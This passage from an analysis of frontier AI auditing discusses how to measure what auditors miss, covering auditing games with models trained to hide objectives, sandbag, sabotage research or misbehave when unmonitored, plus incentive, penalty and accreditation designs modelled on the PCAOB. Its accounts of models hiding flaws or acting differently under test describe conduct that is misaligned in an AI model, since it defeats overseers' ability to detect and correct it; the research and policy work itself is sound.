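Vigilant incentives could discourage auditors from reporting their own mistakes, even without a bribe. Suppose an auditor approves a model, and six months later the auditor's staff discover a danger they should have found during the audit. If they report it, the auditor has to return the payment. The government could let auditors keep most of the money when they promptly report their own mistakes, and take back all of it when someone else finds the failure first.

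## Measuring how much an auditor misses

A government that wants to take money back from careless auditors has to find out what they missed, and the auditors' records don't help much. An auditor who detects nothing and one who is good enough to make every company safe both have nothing to report, so their records look the same. A mediocre auditor, who catches some companies without deterring them, looks the most vigilant.

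### What a clean report is worth

A clean report is evidence of safety only if a dangerous model would have been less likely to get one. Write d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate, the chance that the auditor flags a safe model. A clean report multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by

(1 − d)/(1 − f).

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this ratio to tests that try to make a model misbehave. If a test succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, one clean result divides the odds of danger by nine. If it instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, a clean result divides the odds by only 1.5. Testers who publish only how often their attacks succeed leave out the success rate against safe models, which is the only difference between these two cases.

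Rare harms are harder to measure. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers to one prompt in 1,000 or one in 2,000. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If none of them produces a harmful answer, the odds that the higher rate is the true one fall by only 23%. Halving those odds would take about 1,400 prompts with no harmful answers. If the two possible rates are one in 100 and one in 200, halving the odds takes only 138 prompts, so existing sets work well for common harms. If they are one in 100,000 and one in 200,000, it takes about 139,000. Kaur therefore recommends sharper tests rather than longer ones for rare harms.

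The UK AI Security Institute found no case in which Anthropic's Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 or a preview of Opus 4.5 sabotaged research. It warned, however, that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that the institute's method might not catch this. Readers can't judge how reassuring the finding is without knowing how often the method catches a model that does sabotage research.

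### Planting flaws for auditors to find

The most direct way to measure a detection rate is to train a model to have a hidden flaw and give it to an auditor who doesn't know what the flaw is. Researchers call this an auditing game. In March 2025, Anthropic asked four teams to investigate a model with a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means gaming the process that scores its behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found it. The game tested only four teams on one flaw, and those teams couldn't play it again once they knew the answer.

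AI agents can repeat an audit as often as researchers like, because each run starts without memory of the last. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes three such agents. The first, an investigator, found the same hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when many copies worked in parallel and pooled their findings. The second holds hundreds of conversations with a model. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. The third had the easiest job, because it builds a test for a behaviour that someone has already specified. Its tests separated models with and without that behaviour in 88% of runs.

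The investigator also depended on tools for examining the model's internal calculations and searching its training data, which an auditor with black-box access would not have.

AuditBench is a much larger test, with 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways and used two kinds of further training to stop the models from confessing. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per attempt and succeeded if at least one was correct.

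With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used another AI model to write many varied texts for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. A tool meant to make models more honest lowered it to 22.3%, because models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time on false leads. Success also depended on how the researchers had planted and hidden the behaviour. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which group is most like a future frontier model with a real hidden problem.

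These rates go out of date quickly. A much better version of *AuditBench*'s honesty tool appeared within months. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that an agent with the new version found the behaviour in 83% to 91% of attempts on two of the four groups of models, compared with 42% to 44% without it. A regulator that measured an auditor's detection rate before such a tool arrived would soon need to measure it again.

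### Why the test needs sound models

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model without one. Two smaller auditing games included such models, with very different results.

In the first, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues trained two models to hide some of their abilities during tests and mixed them with three sound models that had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A separate team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart. It missed one of the two flawed models and flagged all three sound ones, so it judged only one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, it found the flawed model it had missed but still judged only two of the five correctly, the same score it would have got by flagging every model without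 testing any.

The second game, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), tested a version of Anthropic's own audit. It included three models trained to sabotage work at Anthropic and two that were not. A human auditor working with an automated agent correctly classified all five within two hours. On their own, the agent's scores and summary exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had noticed evidence against the other two in individual transcripts, but left it out when combining thousands of transcripts into a report. This was an easy test, because the saboteurs made no special effort to hide.

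### How planted tests mislead

An auditor may miss a planted flaw because the model barely shows it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened a smaller version of the AuditBench models and kept seven in which the planted behaviour was clear enough. Without such a check, a faint flaw makes a good auditor look worse at detection than it is.

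Ordinary tests can also miss a real flaw. Kane and colleagues trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions suggested that nobody would review the answers. They then tried ten standard attacks on these models and on five sound ones. The attacks produced the bad behaviour equally often in both groups. Retraining about 5% of each model's parameters on examples of the suspected behaviour did distinguish the two groups, because models that already had the behaviour learned it faster. An auditor would still have to guess roughly what to look for, and the researchers haven't tried the method in a realistic audit.

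They also tried the retraining method on a flaw that nobody had planted. Another group's large search had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, claimed to have run code when it hadn't. The method distinguished this behaviour from two others that the search had looked for but not found. Natural flaws are probably more realistic than planted ones, but any auditor can look them up once they are published.

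When measuring how much an auditor misses, the mix of flaws matters as much as their number. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes a method for detecting deliberate underperformance, set to raise false alarms on 10% of genuine models. In its basic trial, the method caught 10 of 11 cases of targeted underperformance and all 10 cases that depended on a trigger, but only 2 of 11 cases of uniform underperformance. It caught 69% of cases overall, but would catch only about 18% if a developer knew to choose uniform underperformance.

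The people who plant the flaws should ideally not know how the auditor works. *EnvOS* (2026), on audits of AI agents that use computers, warns that its results should not be read as unbiased detection rates, because its researchers built many of the flaws after seeing the detector. It also counts cases with no verdict separately from flaws caught, flaws missed and sound cases rejected, which stops an auditor from improving its score by declining to judge hard cases. In *CrossAudit* (2026), a trial with 43 planted defects lost its blinding because anyone could work out the answer key from the public program that generated the defects.

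Auditors can also train to the test. AuditBench is public, so an auditor could tune its tools to the 14 behaviours without getting better at finding anything else. Anthropic admits to a milder problem, which is that it developed its investigator agent on the same game it used to measure the agent's success. Auditors would have more reason to train to the test if their pay depended on their scores. Brundage and colleagues want audit criteria protected against gaming, and propose that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund independent checks on the quality of audits. The obvious way to protect tests that use planted flaws is to keep the flaws secret and use each one only once, but this makes every test more expensive.

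A rate measured on planted flaws may also not apply to real ones because, as Anthropic cautions, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

### How many flaws are enough?

Suppose an auditor finds 12 of 20 planted flaws. Its measured detection rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 39% to 78%, so its true rate could be well above the 42% needed for deterrence in the race example or slightly below it. If it finds 120 of 200, the interval narrows to between 53% and 67%. Finding 18 of about 30 flaws would be just enough to put the whole interval above 42%.

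Ranking auditors takes far more flaws. To tell an auditor that catches 60% of flaws from one that catches 50% four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need to give each a separate set of nearly 400 flaws. Giving both auditors the same flaws would reduce the number somewhat. With too few flaws, any scheme that pays slightly more for slightly better detection would mostly reward luck.

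Existing games are much smaller than this. The interval is 40% to 89% for the seven out of ten behaviours that Anthropic's agent found, and 44% to 100% for the three out of three saboteurs found in the later game. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate a detection rate from ten models and one team of auditors.

Repeating a test on the same flaw doesn't make up for testing too few flaws. AuditBench has 896 runs for each set of tools but only 14 behaviours, so it can estimate precisely how often an auditor detects those behaviours, but only roughly how often it would detect others. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a blinded test in which an AI auditor looked for errors planted in models that predict patients' outcomes. The auditor missed one reversed effect in all three of its runs, although a simple script found it.

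Cost is the other limit. If an audit with direct evidence costs $1 million, 20 full audits of models with planted flaws would cost $20 million. Testers could save money by planting several flaws in one model or giving auditors less time, but auditors would probably find less in less time. AI agents are much cheaper to test as auditors, which helps explain why so many of the published rates are for them. But they are an imperfect substitute for an audit firm, since they sometimes struggle where people wouldn't, such as in keeping track of a long investigation.

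### Two auditors and one model

Comparing two independent audits of the same model is another way to estimate how many flaws auditors miss, and it doesn't require planting any. Suppose the first auditor finds 12 flaws, the second finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The first auditor found 6 of the second's 10, which suggests a detection rate of 60%. If 12 flaws are 60% of the total, there are 20 altogether. The auditors found 16 between them, so about four remain. In general, if the auditors find a and b flaws and m of them appear on both lists, the estimated total is ab/m.

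This method, known as capture-recapture, is imprecise with so few flaws. The 60% estimate is based on 6 flaws out of 10, which gives a 95% interval of 31% to 83%. A more serious weakness is that the method assumes a flaw found by one auditor is no more or less likely to be found by the other. If the model has ten further flaws that neither auditor's tools can detect, the real total is 30 and the first auditor's detection rate is only 40%, but the calculation still gives 60%. When auditors have different specialities, the estimated rate is too low instead. If the two auditors had found only two flaws in common, the estimated total would be 60 and the first auditor's rate 20%, even if each was excellent in its own field.

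In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested the method by estimating how many actions AI agents had taken, including those missing from every log, in runs where the true number was known. In the main live trial, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. (Theodoro had set aside another 23 runs because of doubts about their integrity.) The method worked because it combined two activity logs with a different kind of source, a record of what had changed by the end of the run. With only the two logs, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs.

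In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose slightly more of the actions that the end-of-run record couldn't show. A 20% increase cut the share of intervals containing the right answer from about 95% to 19%, but the intervals barely widened, so a reader couldn't have detected the failure from their width. In one setting, matching records by what the action did instead of by an exact identifier cut the share from 95% to 40%. Auditors have no exact identifiers for flaws, so someone has to decide whether two differently worded findings describe the same flaw.

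AI auditors probably share blind spots. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites a finding that nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent votes. It also cites an older experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 independently written versions of the same program tended to fail together. Hiring a second firm therefore isn't enough if both firms use the same tools. A second auditor with different methods and access would give a more believable estimate of how much the first one missed.

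### When auditors agree

Agreement between auditors is easier to measure, but it says less about what they miss. *CUAAudit* (2026), which compares AI auditors of computer-using agents, uses a standard measure called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e).

Here p_o is how often two auditors agree and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. Two auditors who each flag 10% of models at random would agree on 82% of them. If they instead agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.44, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

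Low agreement between auditors is a warning that at least one is wrong or that they understand the question differently. High agreement is less informative, because two auditors who pass every model agree completely.

The same auditor can also reach different results under different settings. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) studied Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations to test another and further models grade the outcome. They measured reward hacking on a scale from 1 to 10. Giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pair of auditor and audited model. Giving it records of the audited model's past behaviour raised the score from 1.7 to 6.1 for another pair. Neither change had a consistent effect on the two other behaviours they studied. A detection rate for a tool like this applies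 only to the settings used to measure it, so a regulator would have to hold the settings constant to compare auditors.

### Back-checks and later incidents

Back-checks, like those in Gujarat, can reveal what auditors missed in real models. The authority should choose models to back-check at random from those an auditor passed. Suppose an auditor correctly flagged 15 dangerous models and passed 100 others. The authority back-checks 20 of the 100 and finds that two are dangerous, which suggests that about ten of the 100 are. The auditor therefore caught about 15 of 25 dangerous models, or 60%. If the back-checkers find only 80% of dangerous models, the estimated number missed rises to 12.5 and the auditor's estimated detection rate falls to about 55%.

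Frontier AI has too few audits for this to work well. If ten developers each had two audits a year, back-checking a fifth of the audits would mean four back-checks. Even if all four found no problems, as many as half of the models that the auditor passed could still be dangerous, at the usual 95% confidence level. Repeating parts of every audit would be more informative, for example by rerunning a few hundred tests or rereading the most suspicious transcripts, as the human auditor did in the sabotage game. The developer would have to keep an exact copy of the model for the second team, which should have more time or deeper access than the first.

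Incidents after release are harder for an auditor to prepare for than planted flaws, but an authority hears about only some of them. The discovery probability is the chance that the authority learns of a failure the auditor missed. Suppose an auditor caught 12 dangerous models, and four that it passed later caused known incidents. Its detection rate appears to be 75%. If the discovery probability is one half, the auditor missed eight models and its rate is 60%. If the probability is one fifth, it missed 20 and its rate is about 38%. The authority sees the same four incidents in each case, so it can't tell from them which rate is right. It also learns of them late, perhaps after the auditor has replaced its tools and staff.

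### Dangers that grow by degrees

The calculations so far treat a flaw as either present or absent, but a dangerous ability can grow gradually from one model to the next. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) describes an auditor who tries to track that growth. The paper places danger on a single scale and assumes the auditor has tests for different levels. The auditor reports the highest level at which a test detects danger. The paper also assumes that tests never raise false alarms, so the reported level can be too low but never too high.

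Let r(u) be the sensitivity of the tests at level u, and Y the model's true level. The chance that the auditor reports a level no higher than x is

exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from x to Y.

If sensitivity is a constant k, the chance of missing a model that has crossed a danger threshold T is e^(−k(Y − T)). The table applies the formula to a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5.

| True danger level | Chance of missing the crossing, k = 2 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.5, falling to 0.1 above level 6 |
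|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14% | 61% | 61% |
| 7 | 2% | 37% | 55% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 22% | 50% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 8% | 41% |

The detection rate of an auditor with k = 0.5 therefore depends on how far a model is past the threshold. The auditor catches 39% of models one level past it and 92% of those five levels past it. On average, its reports also settle at about 1/k, or two levels, below the truth. The last column shows what happens if nobody pays for tests of the more severe dangers. The auditor still performs as well near the threshold, but has a 41% chance of missing even the most dangerous model.

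Bova and colleagues describe two ways testing can fail. If auditors test only for dangers close to those they have already seen, their estimates can suddenly fall behind when models improve. If they test mainly below the threshold, they may notice the crossing much too late. Spending the whole budget on tests at the threshold would also be a mistake, because nobody would see the danger approaching. The researchers recommend dividing the budget between the current frontier and more severe dangers. In their simulations, competition between developers gradually reduces spending on new tests, but estimates stay accurate for a while because of earlier investment. An auditor with a good record on past models may therefore still misjudge the next one.

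They did not estimate r(u) for any real auditor. They looked at published work by METR and Apollo Research and found it hard to convert into sensitivities. The figures in those reports, such as the share of tasks a model completed or the share of its responses that showed scheming, describe the model under test and don't show how likely the tests were to reveal a danger at each level. One could try to measure this by training models to hide abilities of different strengths and recording which ones the auditor catches. Testing five levels with 20 models each would take 100 models, and the interval for each level would still be about as wide as the one for 12 out of 20.

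## Checking the auditors

A vigilant incentive works only if somebody finds out what the auditor missed. Bova et al. assume that the government always does, but in practice it may never learn of some failures. An auditor that expects its failures to stay hidden has little reason to fear having its payment taken back.

### What hidden failures do to the payment

If the government discovers every failure, the payment only has to cover the profit gap between low-quality and high-quality auditing, plus a little more if low-quality auditors sometimes catch unsafe companies. The model can be extended to a government that discovers only some failures, where q now stands for the probability that it discovers a failure. As before, g is the payment, r_h and r_l are the high-quality and low-quality auditors' profits without it, and p_l is the low-quality auditor's detection rate.

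Suppose companies are safe only under a high-quality auditor. That auditor has missed nothing, so it earns r_h + g. The low-quality auditor faces two unsafe companies and fails to catch both with probability 1 − p_l². It therefore loses the payment with probability q(1 − p_l²) and earns, on average,

r_l + g[1 − q(1 − p_l²)].

Investing in quality pays when r_h + g is larger than this, which means

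g > (r_l − r_h)/(q(1 − p_l²)).

With a profit gap of 1, the payment has to exceed these amounts:

| Discovery probability | Low-quality auditor detects nothing | Detects 30% | Detects 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| 0.25 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 13.3 |

If the authority learns of only a quarter of failures, the payment rises from one to four times the profit gap. With a gap of $500,000 per audit, the payment is $2 million per audit, or $40 million a year for 20 audits.

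Bad auditors would earn almost as much as good ones under this arrangement. With a payment of 4.2, a high-quality auditor earns 3.2 per audit. A low-quality auditor keeps the payment three times out of four and earns 3.15 on average. A firm with no tools would therefore make a good living, and others would soon copy it.

Up to a point, back-checking more audits costs less than raising the payment. Suppose the authority learns of failures only through back-checks, that a back-check never misses a failure, and that each one costs $1 million. If the authority back-checks a quarter of audits, it spends an average of $2.25 million per audit on payments and back-checks together. If it back-checks half, it spends $1.5 million. Spending is lowest when it back-checks about 70% of audits, far more than the 20% of readings that the colleges repeated in Gujarat.

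The discovery probability also differs between dangers. Somebody will probably notice if a model leaks customers' data, but there may be no sign for years that a model could help a stranger make a pathogen. A payment based on the average discovery probability would encourage auditors to buy tools for the first kind of danger and neglect the second.

### When penalties drive out good auditors

The government could instead fine auditors for the failures it discovers. If it takes back the payment and also charges a penalty F, the left side of the formula becomes g + F. With a discovery probability of 0.25, an auditor needs more than 4 at stake, but most of that can now be a fine that good auditors rarely pay.

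The table shows what auditors earn per audit at that discovery probability. As before, high-quality auditors detect 60% of unsafe companies and low-quality auditors detect none.

| Scheme | High-quality auditor, companies it can deter | High-quality auditor, companies it can't deter | Low-quality auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment 1.2, no penalty | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Payment 4.2, no penalty | 3.20 | 2.53 | 3.15 |
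| Payment 1.2, penalty 3 | 0.20 | −0.47 | 0.15 |
| Payment 1.2, penalty 9 | 0.20 | −1.43 | −1.35 |

A penalty of 3 gives auditors the same reason to invest as the payment of 4.2, at less than a third of the cost. But it also makes good auditors lose money on reckless companies, because they will still miss some of what those companies do. A good auditor would leave the market if it couldn't deter more than about 30% of its clients, while a bad one could still make a small profit. A penalty of 9 would drive out bad auditors, but good ones would also leave if they couldn't deter more than about 12% of their clients.

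In an appendix, Bova et al. tested a penalty for auditors and found that a large enough one removed low-quality auditing at all but the lowest risks. They argue that auditors' fines could be much smaller than those for AI companies, because auditors don't stand to win the race. They also warn that if good auditors are likely to receive large fines, there may be no auditors left. They would therefore protect an auditor that had done everything it could and hadn't misled anyone about how confident to be.

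This resembles a negligence rule, under which an auditor is penalized for careless work but not for every danger it misses. If the authority could apply the rule perfectly, penalties could be very high without scaring off good auditors. Even a low error rate can change that. Suppose the authority wrongly blames good auditors in 5% of audits where the companies were safe. The amount at stake would then have to exceed 5 instead of 4, and a good auditor paid 1.2 would make a small loss even on companies it can deter.

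Penalties also can't exceed what an auditor can pay. A non-profit with 20 staff has few assets, so a $10 million fine is not much worse for it than bankruptcy. The threat of losing its licence may work better. An auditor that expects to do 20 more audits at a profit of 0.2 each would lose 4 in future profit, and with the payment of 1.2 it would have 5.2 at stake. But the auditor has to believe that the authority would revoke its licence, which is doubtful if the auditor is one of only two or three firms that can test for biological risks.

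### Promising to check, or deciding case by case

An authority with limited staff has to decide which clean reports to check. It could commit to a level of checking in advance, or wait for the reports and use its judgement. *Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) compares these approaches in a model of financial auditing.

1. A company wants to invest in a project that is equally likely to be good or bad.
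2. An auditor decides how hard to look. Good projects always get a clean report. The auditor detects a bad one with probability β, and a higher β costs more effort.
3. Someone acting for investors can check a clean report. If the project is bad, the check reveals this with probability a, and a higher a costs more.
4. If the check reveals a bad project, the investment doesn't go ahead and the auditor suffers a loss L.

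The auditor's best choice is

β = aL/(2k),

where k measures how costly effort is. Doubling the expected level of checking therefore doubles the auditor's detection rate.

Under commitment, the checker sets *a* before the auditor starts work and can't change it later. Under judgement, the checker decides after seeing the report, with the help of a private clue about whether the project is bad. The clue stands for the expertise of a fellow auditor. Most clean reports are correct, so without a good clue, the checker sees little point in checking one thoroughly after it arrives. The auditor expects this and makes less effort.

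In a worked example of the model, the investment is 80% of c, which measures how costly checking is, and L is 80% of k.

| Approach | Chance that a check exposes a bad project | Auditor's detection rate | Bad projects that escape both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement with no clue | 37% | 15% | 54% |
| Commitment | 48% | 19% | 42% |
| Judgement with a perfect clue | 80% | 32% | 14% |

Gao and colleagues prove that judgement is better for investors only if the clue is informative enough. In this example, investors are about as well off as under commitment if the checker knows the truth just 5% of the time and gets no clue the rest of the time. If checking costs four times as much, the figure rises to 8%.

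But the investors in the model also care about the cost of checking, and judgement saves money by leaving good projects alone. If the aim is to let fewer bad projects through, judgement does better only when the checker knows the truth in at least about 27% of cases. This higher figure seems more relevant to frontier AI, where an undetected failure could hurt many people who don't pay for the checks.

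Penalties also work better when the checker can commit. If the penalty L doubles from 40% to 80% of k, a checker that gets no clue and cannot commit reduces its checking slightly, from 38% to 37%, because it trusts auditors more. A checker that can commit increases its checking from 44% to 48%, because auditors now respond more strongly to the threat.

Judgement may look better in the model than it would in practice, because the model assumes that the checker wants what investors want. Professional peers may go easy on each other because they will swap roles later. Gao and colleagues mention this problem but leave it for future research. It would be serious in AI, where a handful of specialist groups would be reviewing one another.

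An authority could promise to check a minimum share of audits at random and use its judgement to decide which others to check. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose a similar mix for AI auditors, combining random checks with checks of high-consequence audits and checks prompted by credible complaints.

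### The inspectors of company auditors

Gao and colleagues based their two approaches on a change in American accounting. Until 2002, firms that audited public companies relied heavily on peer review. Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts, went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other work. Deloitte gave Andersen a clean peer review around the time of the collapse.

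Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB is a non-profit supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. Public companies and broker-dealers fund the PCAOB through compulsory fees, and the SEC approves its budget.

Firms must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to audit a US-listed company. The board annually inspects firms with more than 100 such clients and inspects the others at least every three years. Its inspectors pick a sample of audits, mostly ones they consider risky, and examine parts of the auditor's files. The board can fine firms, ban individuals and cancel a firm's registration. In 2024, it fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million, its largest fine at the time, because staff had cheated on training exams.

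The board's inspectors reported that in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. At the four largest firms, the 2024 figure was about 20%. The rates for all audits are probably lower, because inspectors look for risky audits to review. A lack of evidence in an audit also doesn't mean that the company's accounts were false.

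That distinction is useful for AI because an inspector can judge whether an auditor's tests support its conclusion without knowing whether the model is dangerous. Inspections could therefore expose a low-quality auditor even if every company it audits is safe, which a vigilant incentive can't do. However, auditors may put their effort into tidying their files instead of improving their tests.

Some of the best evidence that inspections work comes from comparing foreign auditors that the board could inspect with those whose governments kept its inspectors out (Lamoreaux 2016). Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in a client's financial controls. Gipper and colleagues (2020) found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings news after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the accounts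 more. Both studies rely on indirect signs of audit quality, because nobody can observe how many errors auditors missed.

Gao and colleagues describe the overall evidence on whether inspections work better than peer review as mixed. The benefits vary with the type of firm and client, and one study they cite found them mainly at the four largest firms. Inspections also place a heavier burden on small firms. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the 2002 law. Those that left tended to be worse auditors, so their exit may have been an improvement, but losing many firms of any kind would harm AI auditing.

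Critics also object to the board's secrecy. By law, the board can't publish its criticisms of a firm's quality controls if the firm fixes the problems within a year. This gives firms a reason to act quickly, but it denies clients and investors information that would help them compare auditors.

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have moved the board's duties into the SEC, but the provision was dropped in the Senate. In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues still described the board as a working non-profit and used it as a model for funding AI auditors.

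### Accreditation, inspection and published results

The board combines several tools that an AI regime could adopt separately. The simplest is a public register of auditors, like the ones some US states are planning, which could list each firm's owners, staff, clients and sources of income. Readers could see which auditors exist and who might influence them, but would learn very little about their skill.

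Accreditation means that an outside body has judged an auditor competent. Kalkar and colleagues propose accrediting auditors for particular kinds of work, so that a firm qualified to assess AI tutors in classrooms wouldn't automatically be qualified to assess an AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Individual evaluators would take proficiency tests, as forensic scientists do. Where possible, the testers would hide the tests among an evaluator's normal cases.

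A hidden test avoids the discovery problem, since the tester already knows the answer, but good auditors can fail it too. Suppose one audit in four is a test with a planted flaw, and the auditor loses its payment if it misses the flaw. A low-quality auditor that finds nothing always fails the test, but a high-quality one with a detection rate of 60% still fails 40% of the time. If the authority has no other way to find misses, the payment has to exceed 1/(0.25 × 0.6), or about 6.7, compared with 4 when it discovers a quarter of real failures. The payment is higher with hidden tests because, in the model, a good auditor can deter real companies from being unsafe but can't deter a planted flaw. Hidden tests are therefore better for deciding who deserves accreditation than for deciding whether to pay for a single audit.

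Accreditation also needs agreed methods, and Kalkar and colleagues say neither the criteria nor the institutions to accredit AI evaluators exist yet. They would start with what an assessor can verify today, such as expertise and record-keeping, and add requirements as researchers validate more methods. Until then, auditors would have to disclose when they had no reliable method for answering a question. All four researchers belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have an interest in how the field develops.

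Governments are working on guidance too. An international network that includes the UK AI Security Institute completed its first best-practice document for third-party evaluators in 2026. The EU's AI Office has held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

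Accreditation shows what an auditor can do, but checking how it did a particular audit takes an inspection. Kalkar and colleagues propose that inspectors accept an audit, accept it with corrections, or find it materially deficient. An auditor whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense. After serious or repeated failures, it couldn't take on new work while the oversight body reviewed its status.

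Inspectors of AI audits would need a legal right to see the auditor's full records, because published reports can leave out important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Someone who has only the published report can't tell whether METR drew the right conclusions. The auditor also has to be able to keep its records. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that giving developers too much control over evaluators' notes and records could undermine independence.

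Repeating a test might not show whether the auditor did it properly. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that an AI system can give different answers to the same input, so a fair inspector would have to allow for chance even when using the same model and settings.

Once inspections begin, the authority could publish each auditor's inspection results, its scores on planted flaws, and the failures it later turned out to have missed. This would help good auditors win clients who want a credible report. Each auditor would have few results at first, so a single bad one could unfairly ruin its reputation. Publishing only the number of dangers each auditor catches would also act as a bounty, because it would reward auditors for each one.

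### The auditor of auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, would combine many of these tools in a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. This body would have the power to hold auditors to account, for example by revoking their accreditation. The government would have final approval of its standards, but the body would otherwise be free to move as fast as the private sector.

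The accreditation programme would have several tiers and endorsements for particular specialities. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people who moved between AI companies and audit firms would have to observe a cooling-off period. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor.

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can provide. At level 1, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At level 2, auditors have more access to non-public information and examine the company more broadly. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. With these levels, inspectors could check whether an auditor that claimed level 2 had the access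 and evidence to justify it.

The proposal covers disagreements between the government and the non-profit in less detail. The government's final approval of standards gives the non-profit legitimacy, but it also lets officials delay or weaken a standard. A test for a new danger may be out of date by the time officials approve it. The government could instead approve general requirements, such as a minimum detection rate, and let the non-profit choose the tests.

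The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a larger role for the government, with a federal clearinghouse that would accredit audit firms, oversee them and assign them to audits. Company fees would fund the clearinghouse, but joining would be voluntary. Companies with a lot to hide would have little reason to join unless customers or governments insisted on it.

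Desai wants minimum qualifications and independent quality review because current US commitments don't define who may carry out an assessment. Kalkar and colleagues would also ban auditors from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate.

### Standards written by evaluators

While governments decide what to do, evaluators have written rules for themselves. The best-known set is AEF-1, a standard of about 19 pages on independence, access and transparency from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says that METR's staff contributed to the standard. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce plans to use it to document its working conditions at OpenAI.

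AEF-1 includes a checklist that evaluators fill in about their own work, which helps readers compare evaluations and spot missing information. But the evaluators who wrote the standard also apply it to themselves, so a completed checklist is more a disclosure than an independent check.

Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that the standard has large gaps. One item covers whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. It doesn't cover someone who left the developer last month, recently finished a consulting job there, or is waiting for a job offer. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks researchers about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

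One of the people who worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. METR correctly answered "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. It also disclosed the talks, which the checklist did not require. Bak-Coleman's evidence for the talks comes from METR's own list of disclosures. A less scrupulous evaluator could have given the same answer and left out the talks.

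Another gap in AEF-1 is that it bars a company from controlling its own evaluator but doesn't expressly bar a rival from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its assessors. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't prevent the assessment. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Bak-Coleman mentions a stricter rule from American heart specialists, under which guideline panel members with ties to a competing product may join the discussion but not vote.

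A few added lines that extend the look-back period and ask about job offers would fix some of these problems. Evaluators' hope of future access is harder to address, and disclosing it changes little because nearly every evaluator has it. Addressing it would require taking away the developer's power to decide which evaluators return.

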